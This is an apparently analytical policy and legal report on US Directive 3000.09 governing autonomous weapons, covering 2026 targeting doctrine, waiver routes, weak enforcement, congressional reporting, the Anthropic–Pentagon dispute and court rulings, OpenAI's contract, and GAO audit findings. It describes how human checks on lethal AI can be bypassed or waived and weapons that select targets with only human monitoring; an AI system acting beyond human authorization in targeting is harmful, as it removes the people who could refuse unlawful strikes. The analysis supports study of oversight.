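Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, writes that deliberate targeting cycles, command authorities and rules of engagement constrain even the most advanced conventional precision weapons. In practice, those constraints depend on analysts, planners, lawyers and pilots. An officer who wanted an unlawful strike would have to persuade or deceive many of them, and any of them could object, delay the strike or report it.

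Autonomous weapons can make most of those people unnecessary. One commander and one operator might launch 50 munitions, each of which finds its own target. Targeting software such as Maven further reduces the number of people needed by doing the work of support staff.

When an illegal order needs more people to carry it out, someone is more likely to refuse. Suppose that each person whose help is essential has a 10% chance of refusing a clearly illegal order. If ten people decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is about 65%. With one operator it is 10%, and with none it is zero. But soldiers do not decide independently, because they watch what others do, and a commander can often replace someone who refuses. The benefit of a larger group is therefore probably smaller than in this calculation.

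The My Lai massacre of 1968 shows that soldiers cannot always be relied on to refuse an unlawful order. Lieutenant William Calley ordered American soldiers to kill unarmed Vietnamese villagers. Some soldiers refused to shoot, and a helicopter crew landed and saved a group of villagers, but others obeyed and hundreds of people died. Military courts later rejected Calley's defense that he had been following orders.

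People also fail to object when they do not know anything is wrong. Before US forces hit the girls' school in Iran, human operators validated the strike with satellite imagery and intelligence reviews, according to Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*. The article blames flawed intelligence more than AI. If that is right, more reviewers would not have helped unless some had better information.

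Supporters of autonomous weapons can fairly argue that machines are better than people at limiting and recording force. A well-designed munition disarms at the edge of its search area even if the officer who launched it is angry and wants to continue. It can also record who logged in, what target they entered and its camera footage. Soldiers forget and sometimes lie, and the public did not learn of the My Lai massacre for more than a year.

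The directive only partly supports this kind of record. It requires technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit. Scharre notes that this requirement was new in 2023 and connects it to the difficulty of explaining deep learning systems. Such an audit could show why the munition mistook a truck for a launcher, but the text does not expressly require a record of who ordered the attack and under what authority.

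How well a weapon's built-in limits prevent unlawful strikes also depends on who can change them. If the officer who wants an unlawful strike can redraw the search area, the munition will stay within the new boundary. A log deters that officer only if someone outside the officer's control will read it. Software is good at enforcing limits already written down, but a pilot who sees a wedding party in the target area can object even without a rule about weddings.

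### The 2026 targeting doctrine and actions started by AI

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of *Joint Targeting*, its doctrine on how forces choose targets and decide what to do about them. The Pentagon has not published the new text, but Bloomberg described it on 25 June. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), a post on a software company's blog, quotes the revision as anticipating "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The revision contrasts these with today's "human in the loop" systems.

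Wondrasek concludes that this ends the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger, which goes further than the quoted words. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), a French-language account of Bloomberg's report, describes AI starting certain steps of the targeting process under a human supervisor. Such a step could be sending a surveillance drone back for another look or firing a missile, and the published excerpts do not make clear which of these the doctrine allows.

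A representative of the Joint Chiefs told Bloomberg that the change followed several years of work and drew on lessons from past operations. A defense official said the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, and that military leaders keep control of each engagement. The official was describing current tools, but the passage on AI-initiated actions is about the future. The doctrine also warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", though Wondrasek reports that it provides no ethical guidelines.

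Paragraph 2.10 requires the Chairman's new joint doctrine on autonomous weapons to follow the directive, so the doctrine does not exempt any weapon from it. A weapon that starts its own attacks would still need senior review unless an exemption applied. The doctrine could have a greater effect on targeting software that the Pentagon does not treat as part of a weapon.

Software has no place in the chain of command, so if it starts an attack that a person only monitors, a commander must already have authorized that kind of attack. The attack then continues unless the monitor stops it, so hesitating doesn't delay the strike as it would if a soldier had to carry out the order.

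Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US special operations forces, can imagine AI determining what to strike. He told an audience that people must first be confident it will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered", according to an Associated Press story in SecurityWeek. A weapon could meet this condition for accuracy even if the officer who ordered its use had no authority to do so.

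Other specialists doubt that a final human approval provides enough control. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses made this point to Congress on 16 September 2026. Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Synthesized Command & Control* that control must start long before an AI requests approval for a specific strike. They are right that earlier choices about targets and data shape the options, but a late veto can still prevent a particular unlawful attack if the person has the time and information to use it.

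Eli Talbert's proposals, which Wondrasek summarizes, would make such a veto more useful. An analyst would find the target, and a different person, the commander, would authorize the attack. The software would hide its confidence score until the analyst had recorded a first judgment, and the analyst would have to give a one-sentence reason. These steps would slow each strike, but at least two people could object to it, and there would be a record of what the analyst thought before seeing the score.

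## The directive's legal force inside and outside the Pentagon

Directive 3000.09 is an order from the Pentagon's leaders to the rest of the department. Congress did not pass it, and it did not go through the public comment process that agencies normally use to make rules for outsiders. It binds program managers and brigade commanders, but the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense can change it.

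### Who can change the directive or set it aside

The Department of War's procedures for developing and approving new directives are in an instruction approved by its Director of Administration and Management. The Secretary outranks that official and could order an exception.

The directive lets the Deputy Secretary waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 may have created a second way to bypass the review. In it, the Department of War (2026) told the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements". GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes this as authority to waive any such requirement that slows the delivery of AI.

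The senior review is not required by statute and can delay a weapon, so the board might try to waive it. However, the directive allows only the Deputy Secretary to waive the review, and the strategy does not mention the directive. The board's lawyers could reply that the Secretary signed the strategy and outranks the Deputy Secretary. If they were right, Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for the board, might be able to use the board to remove a review in which he normally has one of three votes. The Pentagon could settle the question with one sentence exempting the directive from the board's powers.

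The strategy could also weaken the directive without any waiver, because it tells officials to treat moving too slowly as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave quite as intended. An official deciding whether a munition has had "sufficient" testing can now cite the Secretary's written preference for speed.

Agencies outside the Defense Department do not have to follow the directive. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic noted in 2023 that the United States still had no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons. The CIA could therefore use an autonomous drone without the three signatures, though other laws and presidential orders would still constrain it. The directive's list of covered organizations also leaves out the Coast Guard, which normally belongs to the Department of Homeland Security.

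### Enforcement inside the department

Enforcement usually depends on officials who can hold up a weapon that lacks the required approvals. The Department of Defense requires the military services to support only weapons that meet the directive's standards. An acquisition official can refuse to move a program to its next stage without the three signatures, and a lawyer can decline to complete the legal review. These checks should stop a program manager who skips required steps, but they are much less likely to stop a weapon that the Secretary wants, because these officials all work for the Secretary.

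Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal code for service members, makes it an offense to violate a lawful general order or regulation. Prosecutors would have trouble applying Article 92 to violations of the directive because the article generally covers only rules for individual conduct, and most of the directive assigns work to offices. Regulations meant for prosecution also usually include a warning that violations are punishable, and the directive has none.

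Article 92 also covers dereliction of duty, which is a better fit. If a commander knowingly used a munition approved only for desert use in a city and it killed civilians, a prosecutor could argue that the commander had neglected the duty to use weapons as approved. The directive gives that duty to combatant commanders, who would normally pass it down through their orders. Such a case is plausible after a disaster but very unlikely over a missing form. A court-martial could not try the under secretaries, who are civilians, so the Vice Chairman is the only senior reviewer subject to military law.

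The directive might help a service member who refuses an order. Under military law, an order is unlawful if it conflicts with a lawful order from a higher authority. If a captain ordered an operator to use an autonomous weapon that had not undergone its required review, the operator could argue that the order conflicted with the Deputy Secretary's directive. But the operator would have to know that the review had not happened, and the argument would fail if the Deputy Secretary had waived the review.

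The Pentagon's inspector general can investigate whether a program skipped its review, demand documents and report to Congress. Service members can bring complaints to inspectors general, and federal law forbids reprisals against them for doing so. Such complaints are probably the most realistic way for a hidden violation to be discovered.

But an inspector general can only recommend a remedy. Hegseth stayed in office after the Pentagon's inspector general found in December 2025 that he had violated a department instruction by using his personal phone to send information about planned strikes in Yemen over Signal, a commercial messaging app. The Secretary can also block some investigations on national security grounds, although Congress must then be told. Presidents can replace inspectors general, and Trump dismissed the Pentagon's in January 2025.

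### Why courts are unlikely to enforce it

Under the Accardi doctrine, courts sometimes make agencies follow their own rules. The doctrine is named after a 1954 Supreme Court case in which a man facing deportation alleged that the Attorney General had improperly influenced the immigration board deciding his appeal. The Attorney General's own regulations left that decision to the board's judgment, and the Court held that the man should have a chance to prove his allegation.

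The doctrine that agencies must follow their own rules can apply to the Pentagon. In *Hammond v. Lenfest* (1968), a federal appeals court held that the Navy had to follow the Defense Department's rules on conscientious objectors when a reservist asked for a discharge. But those rules existed partly to protect people like him. The Supreme Court gives agencies more freedom to depart from rules that mainly govern their internal procedures, unless the departure seriously harms the person complaining. A judge would probably treat Directive 3000.09 as an internal rule of this kind, because it tells officials how to develop and approve weapons and gives no individual a right to a hearing or a decision.

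Lawsuits by outsiders face further obstacles. An advocacy group would have to show that a skipped review had injured it, not just that it disagreed with the policy. The Administrative Procedure Act, the basis for most suits against federal agencies, also excludes military authority exercised in the field in time of war from judicial review.

Relatives of people killed in a strike have suffered a real injury, but judges usually treat the decision to attack as a political question that courts should not answer. In 2010, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused on this ground to hear a suit over the 1998 US missile attack on a Sudanese pharmaceutical factory. In 2017, it gave the same reason for dismissing a suit over a drone strike that killed two Yemeni men.

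A rival weapons company might have a better chance in court. Companies that lose a bid for a federal contract can protest if the agency ignored the terms of its own solicitation. If the Pentagon's solicitation required bidders to comply with the directive, a losing bidder could argue that the winning weapon did not comply. A judge might then have to consider whether the weapon met the directive's standards, even though the company was only protecting its business.

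### What Congress requires the Pentagon to report

Congress has added three reporting duties through its annual defense authorization acts, which the Congressional Research Service listed in March 2026.

| Act | Signed into law | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024, section 251 | 22 December 2023 | Notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, describing the change and the reasons for it |
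| Fiscal 2025, section 1066 | 23 December 2024 | Report each year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons |
| Fiscal 2026, section 1061 | 18 December 2025 | Notify Congress of any waiver issued under the directive |

The Secretary cannot waive these duties with a memo, because they are federal law. But they only require the Pentagon to tell Congress what it has done, not to follow the directive. The Secretary could abolish the senior review on 1 March, send the committees an explanation by 31 March, and still comply with section 251. Congress would then have to pass a law or use its control of the budget to bring the review back.

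The duty to report waivers fills a gap in the directive, which does not require the Deputy Secretary to tell Congress about them. This duty may discourage waivers that would be embarrassing to explain. But it covers only waivers issued under the directive, so the Pentagon might argue that a waiver from the Barrier Removal Board need not be reported. If the Pentagon abolished the senior review, there would be no waivers to report.

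The annual reporting requirement is less vulnerable because it concerns the weapons themselves and would survive if the Pentagon canceled the directive. However, it applies to "lethal autonomous weapon systems", a term the directive does not use, and the Pentagon could argue that the term excludes a supervised gun for shooting down missiles. Some members of Congress have proposed going further by writing the directive's rules into law.

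### The "any lawful use" policy

A contract could bind the Pentagon more tightly than a directive does, because the Secretary alone can rewrite a directive but usually needs the company's agreement to change a contract's basic terms.

In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth sought to keep AI companies from using contracts this way. He directed the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. The stated reason was that the department needs models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

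A use can be lawful and still violate the directive. If the Army fielded an autonomous munition without the three required signatures, it would break department policy but might still comply with every statute and the law of war. An AI company whose contract allows "any lawful use" would therefore have no clear grounds to object if the Pentagon ignored the directive.

### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

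Anthropic's terms for Claude already included limits of this kind. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

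In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI made possible. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

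Anthropic's limit was stricter than the directive, which allows fully autonomous weapons that pass review. If the Pentagon had accepted the limit, it would have contractually given up a choice that the directive leaves to Pentagon officials.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the Pentagon had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

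Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. Hegseth made a formal supply chain determination on 3 March. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

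Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes a memorandum in which Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons. He cited the refusal and Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". He also mentioned that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. That exchange made him doubt that the software would keep working when the military needed it. According to media reports in the court record, the operation was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the exchange was a misunderstanding.

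The Pentagon has a good argument that a supplier should not decide which missions the military carries out, and Amodei publicly agreed that military decisions belong to the department. But a company that declines to sell its product for one use does not control the mission, because the Pentagon can buy from someone else. It is harder to say whether the government may also exclude the company from other defense work.

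### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. One, Section 3252 of Title 10, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a product. The other, passed in 2018, applies to the actions of "any person", and challenges to it go directly to the D.C. Circuit.

The D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation made under the 2018 law while it considered the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces part of the order. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war.

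The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused section 3252. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum that it wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The court did not dispute that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers.

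On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that a supply chain risk exists under the 2018 law if someone may "manipulate" a product to deny its use, even with good intentions. Anthropic had no remote off switch, but it shaped Claude's behavior whenever it trained a new version, and the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

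Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law required deliberate subversion because it lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage". In her view, the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" on how the government uses its product.

The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law. The courts disagree most about motive. Anthropic's refusal is a good explanation for why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but a weaker one for why Hegseth told contractors to cut all ties with the company. Only the California court reviewed that order.

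The majority's reading could also apply to many other AI developers. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every large AI model fits that description, and every developer shapes its models' behavior through training. Anthropic differed mainly in refusing to accept the Pentagon's terms.

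The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and bar its use in defense work, according to the Associated Press report *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* describes the same concern, that companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

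The petition was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for that forecast, since full-court rehearings are rare.

### What OpenAI's contract takes from the directive

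OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes part of the contract. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", but OpenAI says its technology will not direct autonomous weapons. The company considers its safeguards stronger than those in Anthropic's earlier contract.

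The first of the published contract's two sentences on autonomous weapons prohibits using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or "Department policy requires human control". This is a weak limit, because the directive requires human judgment, which the United States distinguishes from human control. The prohibition may never apply to a particular weapon unless some other rule requires human control over it. Even if the parties used "human control" loosely to include human judgment, as OpenAI could argue, the limit would be no stricter than the directive.

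The second sentence cites the current text with its correct date, "DoD Directive 3000.09 (dtd 25 January 2023)". It states that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must undergo rigorous testing before deployment, but does not mention the senior review or the human-judgment rule.

OpenAI's technical safeguards may matter more. It provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety software and has security-cleared staff involved in the work. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model installed on the weapon itself. This is probably true of a munition that has to work through jamming, but a model in a data center could still choose targets and send instructions to drones over a working data link. The ban on installing models on weapons would not prevent this, so OpenAI would have to rely on its safety software and staff to catch it.

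| | Anthropic's earlier terms | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on autonomous weapons | Prohibits lethal autonomous warfare | Applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| Effect of a change in Pentagon policy | None | Could remove the limit |
| Technical enforcement | None | Cloud-only access and safety software that OpenAI runs and updates |
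| View of how the Pentagon uses the model | No direct view | OpenAI says it can verify that its limits hold |

OpenAI seems to have more practical power to interrupt the Pentagon's use of its model than Anthropic had. Yet Michael had cited Anthropic's ability to change its model's guardrails as a security risk. This suggests that the Pentagon cared more about whether a supplier would accept "all lawful purposes" than about how much technical control the supplier kept over its model.

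### Whether the contract still binds after the policy changes

OpenAI says its contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so its systems must meet today's standards even if those policies change. Katrina Mulligan, who leads its national security partnerships, said the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that the published wording of OpenAI's contract does not fix the law at the date of signing. They read "all lawful purposes" as whatever the law allows when the Pentagon uses the system. Contracts that fix the law at signing normally do so in an explicit clause, and OpenAI has not published one. Howard and Versweyveld also read the sentence about the directive as a description of existing policy, not a new promise.

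Several other lawyers doubt that the terms restrict the Pentagon much. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, noted that the Pentagon "can, of course, change its own policies whenever it wants". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed with an OpenAI employee who had called most of the wording window dressing.

The critics are right about the sentence on human control. It refers to department policy without giving a date, so it most naturally means whatever policy is in force at the time. If the Pentagon withdrew a rule requiring human control, the limit based on that rule would disappear too.

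The sentence about testing is harder to dismiss, because it gives the directive's date and uses the word "must". If the Pentagon replaced the directive with one that no longer required realistic testing, then put OpenAI's model into a targeting system without such testing, OpenAI could argue that the contract had made the 2023 testing standard a condition of use. The Pentagon would reply that the sentence only described a policy that no longer existed. The Pentagon's reading is somewhat stronger, since the sentence begins with "Per" and does not state that the parties adopt the directive's rules as their own.

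Howard and Versweyveld go too far when they suggest that the government's power to change the law would defeat even a clear promise. One of their main examples is a 1911 case about a couple who had been given free passes for life by a railroad. Congress later banned free passes, so the railroad could no longer lawfully honor the deal. But canceling the directive would not make it illegal to test a weapon, so the Pentagon could still keep a promise to test one.

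Another of their examples, *United States v. Winstar* (1996), partly helps OpenAI. Regulators had promised favorable accounting rules to savings banks that took over failing ones, and Congress then changed the rules. The Supreme Court accepted that Congress could do this but held the government liable for breaking its promise. A company can therefore have a valid claim even when the government is free to change its policy.

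Winning that claim might still not stop the Pentagon. Courts that hear federal contract disputes mostly award money, and OpenAI says its own remedy is to end the contract. Ending it could be risky after the D.C. Circuit's ruling. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk a similar designation. OpenAI would be in a better position than Anthropic if the Pentagon had clearly broken an agreed term, but the wording is so ambiguous that the Pentagon could deny doing so.

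A company that wanted lasting protection could attach the 2023 text to its contract and have the Pentagon promise to meet specified testing and review requirements even if it later changed or canceled the directive. The Pentagon could refuse to sign, and its contracting policy has given officials a reason to refuse since January 2026.

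## What is known of compliance since 2012

In March 2019, more than six years after Ashton Carter signed the original directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". This is the clearest statement officials have made about how often the Pentagon has used the review. When DefenseScoop looked into the reviews in 2023, officials would no longer say how many there had been.

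### What officials have disclosed

The 2019 statement meant that nobody had identified a weapon that needed the review. The United States did have autonomous weapons, but the Phalanx and similar defenses were exempt. The directive did not yet require programs to document their exemptions, so outsiders had little way to check whether a program had classified its weapon correctly.

Over several months in 2023, DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon whether it had approved any autonomous weapons under the revised directive. A spokesperson replied that the department was always evaluating which reviews its systems needed but could not discuss any particular weapon. Horowitz described "lots of conversations" about different systems but also declined to name one. When DefenseScoop asked whether declining to discuss specific weapons was official policy, the spokesperson had nothing to add.

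At a conference in August 2023, a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy and AI went slightly further, saying that the department had "started that process" but that the details were "not unclassified". This is the best public evidence that at least one weapon entered review after the revision, but it is weak. The expert may have meant early consultations with the working group, and did not say what kind of weapon was involved or how the process ended.

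In November 2023, a Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon for deployment (Bajak, 2023, *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*). In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote in a primer that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing such weapons or already had them. The primer names no weapon that has entered, passed or failed the senior review.

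There is just as little on record about waivers. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual defense bill, discusses the waiver at length but mentions none that the Pentagon has granted. That is weak evidence that there have been none, because the Pentagon had no specific duty to tell Congress about each waiver until December 2025, and the notices now go to congressional committees. Each notice must arrive within 30 days and give the reason for the waiver, the weapon or technology it covers and how long it should last, according to the statutory text in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws. The notice must be unclassified, but the Pentagon can add a classified annex.

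A waiver could also outlast the period stated in the notice. Basumallik and colleagues recommend that Congress require an update when that happens, and regular updates on any waiver with no end date. They warn that a waiver from an earlier year might otherwise not appear in the Pentagon's annual reports on autonomous weapons.

### Why the record is so thin

One possible explanation is that few weapons have needed the review. The exemptions cover most guided missiles and most automatic defenses, and a program can build and test prototypes before the first review. In Bajak's article, Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy pilot, said of the Pentagon's AI that "there's no AI running around on its own". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) found that the department was not publicly known to be using any frontier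 AI model (one of the most advanced general-purpose models) in an autonomous weapon.

This explanation fits the years before 2019 well but has become less convincing as the technology has spread. Bajak reported in 2023 that scientists, companies and Pentagon officials largely agreed that the United States would have fully autonomous lethal weapons within a few years.

Another possibility is that programs avoided autonomy so that they would not have to go through the review. Horowitz wrote in 2025 that myths about the directive were holding autonomous weapons back through "fear of bureaucratic constraints". A manager may keep an operator in charge of every target because they wrongly believe the policy bans these weapons, or because they do not want to seek three signatures. Horowitz was in a good position to see this, but he does not name a program that dropped an autonomous mode.

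The Pentagon may also be conducting reviews in secret. The August 2023 remark supports this directly, as does the change from a plain answer in 2019 to a refusal in 2023. Confirming a review could reveal to an enemy what kind of weapon to prepare for, which is an ordinary reason for secrecy. But that would not prevent the department from publishing a yearly total, and officials have not explained why they can't.

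These explanations can all be true of different weapons or different years. The most likely account is that few weapons needed review before 2019, partly because programs avoided autonomy, and that secrecy has hidden at least some activity since 2023. The evidence that secrecy has hidden activity is mostly one anonymous remark.

The annual report that Congress has required since the fiscal 2025 defense act could settle much of this. As DefenseScoop (2024) described the bill shortly before it became law, the report must cover the weapons that officials have approved, are still reviewing or have refused to approve, along with any waivers and their dates. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The Congressional Research Service described the requirement twice in the spring of 2026, and Basumallik and colleagues did so in July, but none of them cites anything from a completed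 report.

If the classified annexes listed a dozen reviews that the unclassified reports left out, secrecy would explain why the public record is thin. If the annexes listed none, investigators would have to look at weapons that never reached review. An auditor could compare the exemption records that programs must now keep with each weapon's early designs. A program that planned an autonomous mode and removed it just before the first review was due probably wanted to avoid the review. If hardly any programs had ever planned such a mode, the record would be thin because few weapons needed review.

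The list of refusals would be especially useful, because several refusals would show that the three officials sometimes stop a weapon. A long list of approvals with no refusals would be harder to interpret, since the working group may persuade programs to fix or withdraw weak proposals before the officials vote.

### Replicator

The Replicator program seemed likely to test the directive. Kathleen Hicks, who had signed the directive's 2023 revision, announced the program in August of that year. She wanted the military to field thousands of expendable drones within two years to keep pace with China, using platforms that were "small, smart, cheap, and many".

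Hicks said that Replicator's systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons and that the department had used autonomy in weapons for decades, citing the Aegis destroyers and the Phalanx. Both statements are accurate, but neither settles whether any Replicator drone needed senior review. The Pentagon would not answer that question for DefenseScoop or the Associated Press, which published Bajak's article.

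The Pentagon named some of its choices in 2024, including the Switchblade 600 loitering munition, Anduril's Altius-600, and two small drones used mainly for reconnaissance, Anduril's Ghost-X and the C-100 from Performance Drone Works. It kept other systems secret.

None of the drones on the public list clearly required senior review. The Switchblade is semi-autonomous, and the reconnaissance drones are outside the directive unless they are armed. The Altius was exempt from review if the Pentagon fielded it only for use with an operator who approves each attack.

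Replicator's publicly disclosed purchases support the view that few weapons have needed review. The Altius shows how a single approval step can keep a drone out of the review process, whether or not anyone added the step for that reason. The secret purchases may or may not include weapons that went through review.

Replicator's scale would make it harder to keep requiring an operator's approval. Bondar and Mande report that a small-drone strike in Ukraine takes three to six people. At that rate, an attack with 1,000 drones at once would take 3,000 to 6,000. Experts told Bajak that faster computing and communication between machines would inevitably push people into supervisory roles, particularly with swarms. A commander who wanted to attack with that many drones and a much smaller staff would have a strong reason to let the drones choose their own targets. Unless an exemption applied, that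 change would require senior review even for a drone the Pentagon had already bought.

### The October 2026 study of Pentagon AI projects

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined some of the Pentagon's AI projects and how the department was carrying out its "Responsible AI" policy in *Artificial Intelligence*, its report of 14 October 2026. A Senate committee had asked for the study.

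The policy comes from a 2021 memo in which the Deputy Secretary set out six "tenets" for putting the department's AI ethical principles into practice. They cover matters such as governance, setting requirements, and testing and monitoring AI. A 2022 plan turned the tenets into 64 tasks. The department's records showed 29 of them unfinished in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

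GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten parts as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, three defense agencies, and the special operations and cyber commands. The projects included software that recognizes targets automatically and agentic AI, which can carry out a series of actions by itself.

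| Subject | Answers from the ten projects |
|---|---|
| Steps to apply the governance tenet | All ten had taken at least one |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance |
| Requirements that match the tenets | Four said they had none |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it; three did not know |
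| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some; four had not |

The most troubling result is that four projects lacked matching requirements. Engineers build and test a system against its requirements, so they can easily leave out a safeguard that the requirements don't include. The three "don't know" answers on monitoring may be less serious, because some projects were at an early stage. The four teams that had found no risks may deserve more attention than the six that had identified some, because finding risks is part of a developer's job. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) emphasizes the six.

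Alissa Czyz, who directed the study, told NPR that the tenets were not binding rules. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," she said, not a department instruction. A team that ignored the tenets departed from Pentagon guidance but did not necessarily violate an order.

The study also found little support for teams that wanted to comply. The council that coordinates the policy did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter. Officials in four parts of the department, including the Joint Staff, said that during the gap they had problems that collaboration could have helped with. The Marine Corps reported that it could not use the department's Responsible AI tools on classified systems, where much weapons work is done. The Air Force reported that it could not learn enough about the data or algorithms behind companies' proprietary models. That could also be a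 problem at the senior review, since the AI principles require systems to be traceable.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address its Responsible AI division's staffing needs. The division had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026. The department agreed to both recommendations by email, but its AI office had told GAO that it was unlikely to fill the vacancies during its restructuring, so hiring may not follow soon. A GAO representative told NPR that the department had carried out neither recommendation by 22 October.

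**The study does not show that any weapon violated Directive 3000.09.** GAO studied the tenets, which are separate from the directive, and some of the projects process surveillance data or help people make decisions. Even target-recognition software may belong to a semi-autonomous weapon that needs no senior review. GAO also warned that the ten projects could not represent the whole department. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and thought the true number was higher. The survey ended in August 2025, before Hegseth told officials in his AI strategy to put more weight on speed.

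The results bear indirectly on the directive. It requires AI in weapons to follow the ethical principles, and the tenets were the department's main program for turning those principles into engineering practice. If a target-recognition project has no requirements based on the tenets, its managers will have less evidence to show the three officials who must verify that it follows the principles. Those officials could demand the evidence anyway, but adding requirements after engineers have designed a weapon is expensive.

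### Cuts to the operational testing office

Both stages of the senior review depend on test evidence. The military services run most of the tests, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation independently checks major programs. Congress created that office in 1983 after failures in weapons such as the M16 rifle and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun.

On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorized civilian positions to 30. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the number had recovered to 45 by September, 64% below the original level. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) breaks down most of these positions by unit.

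| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
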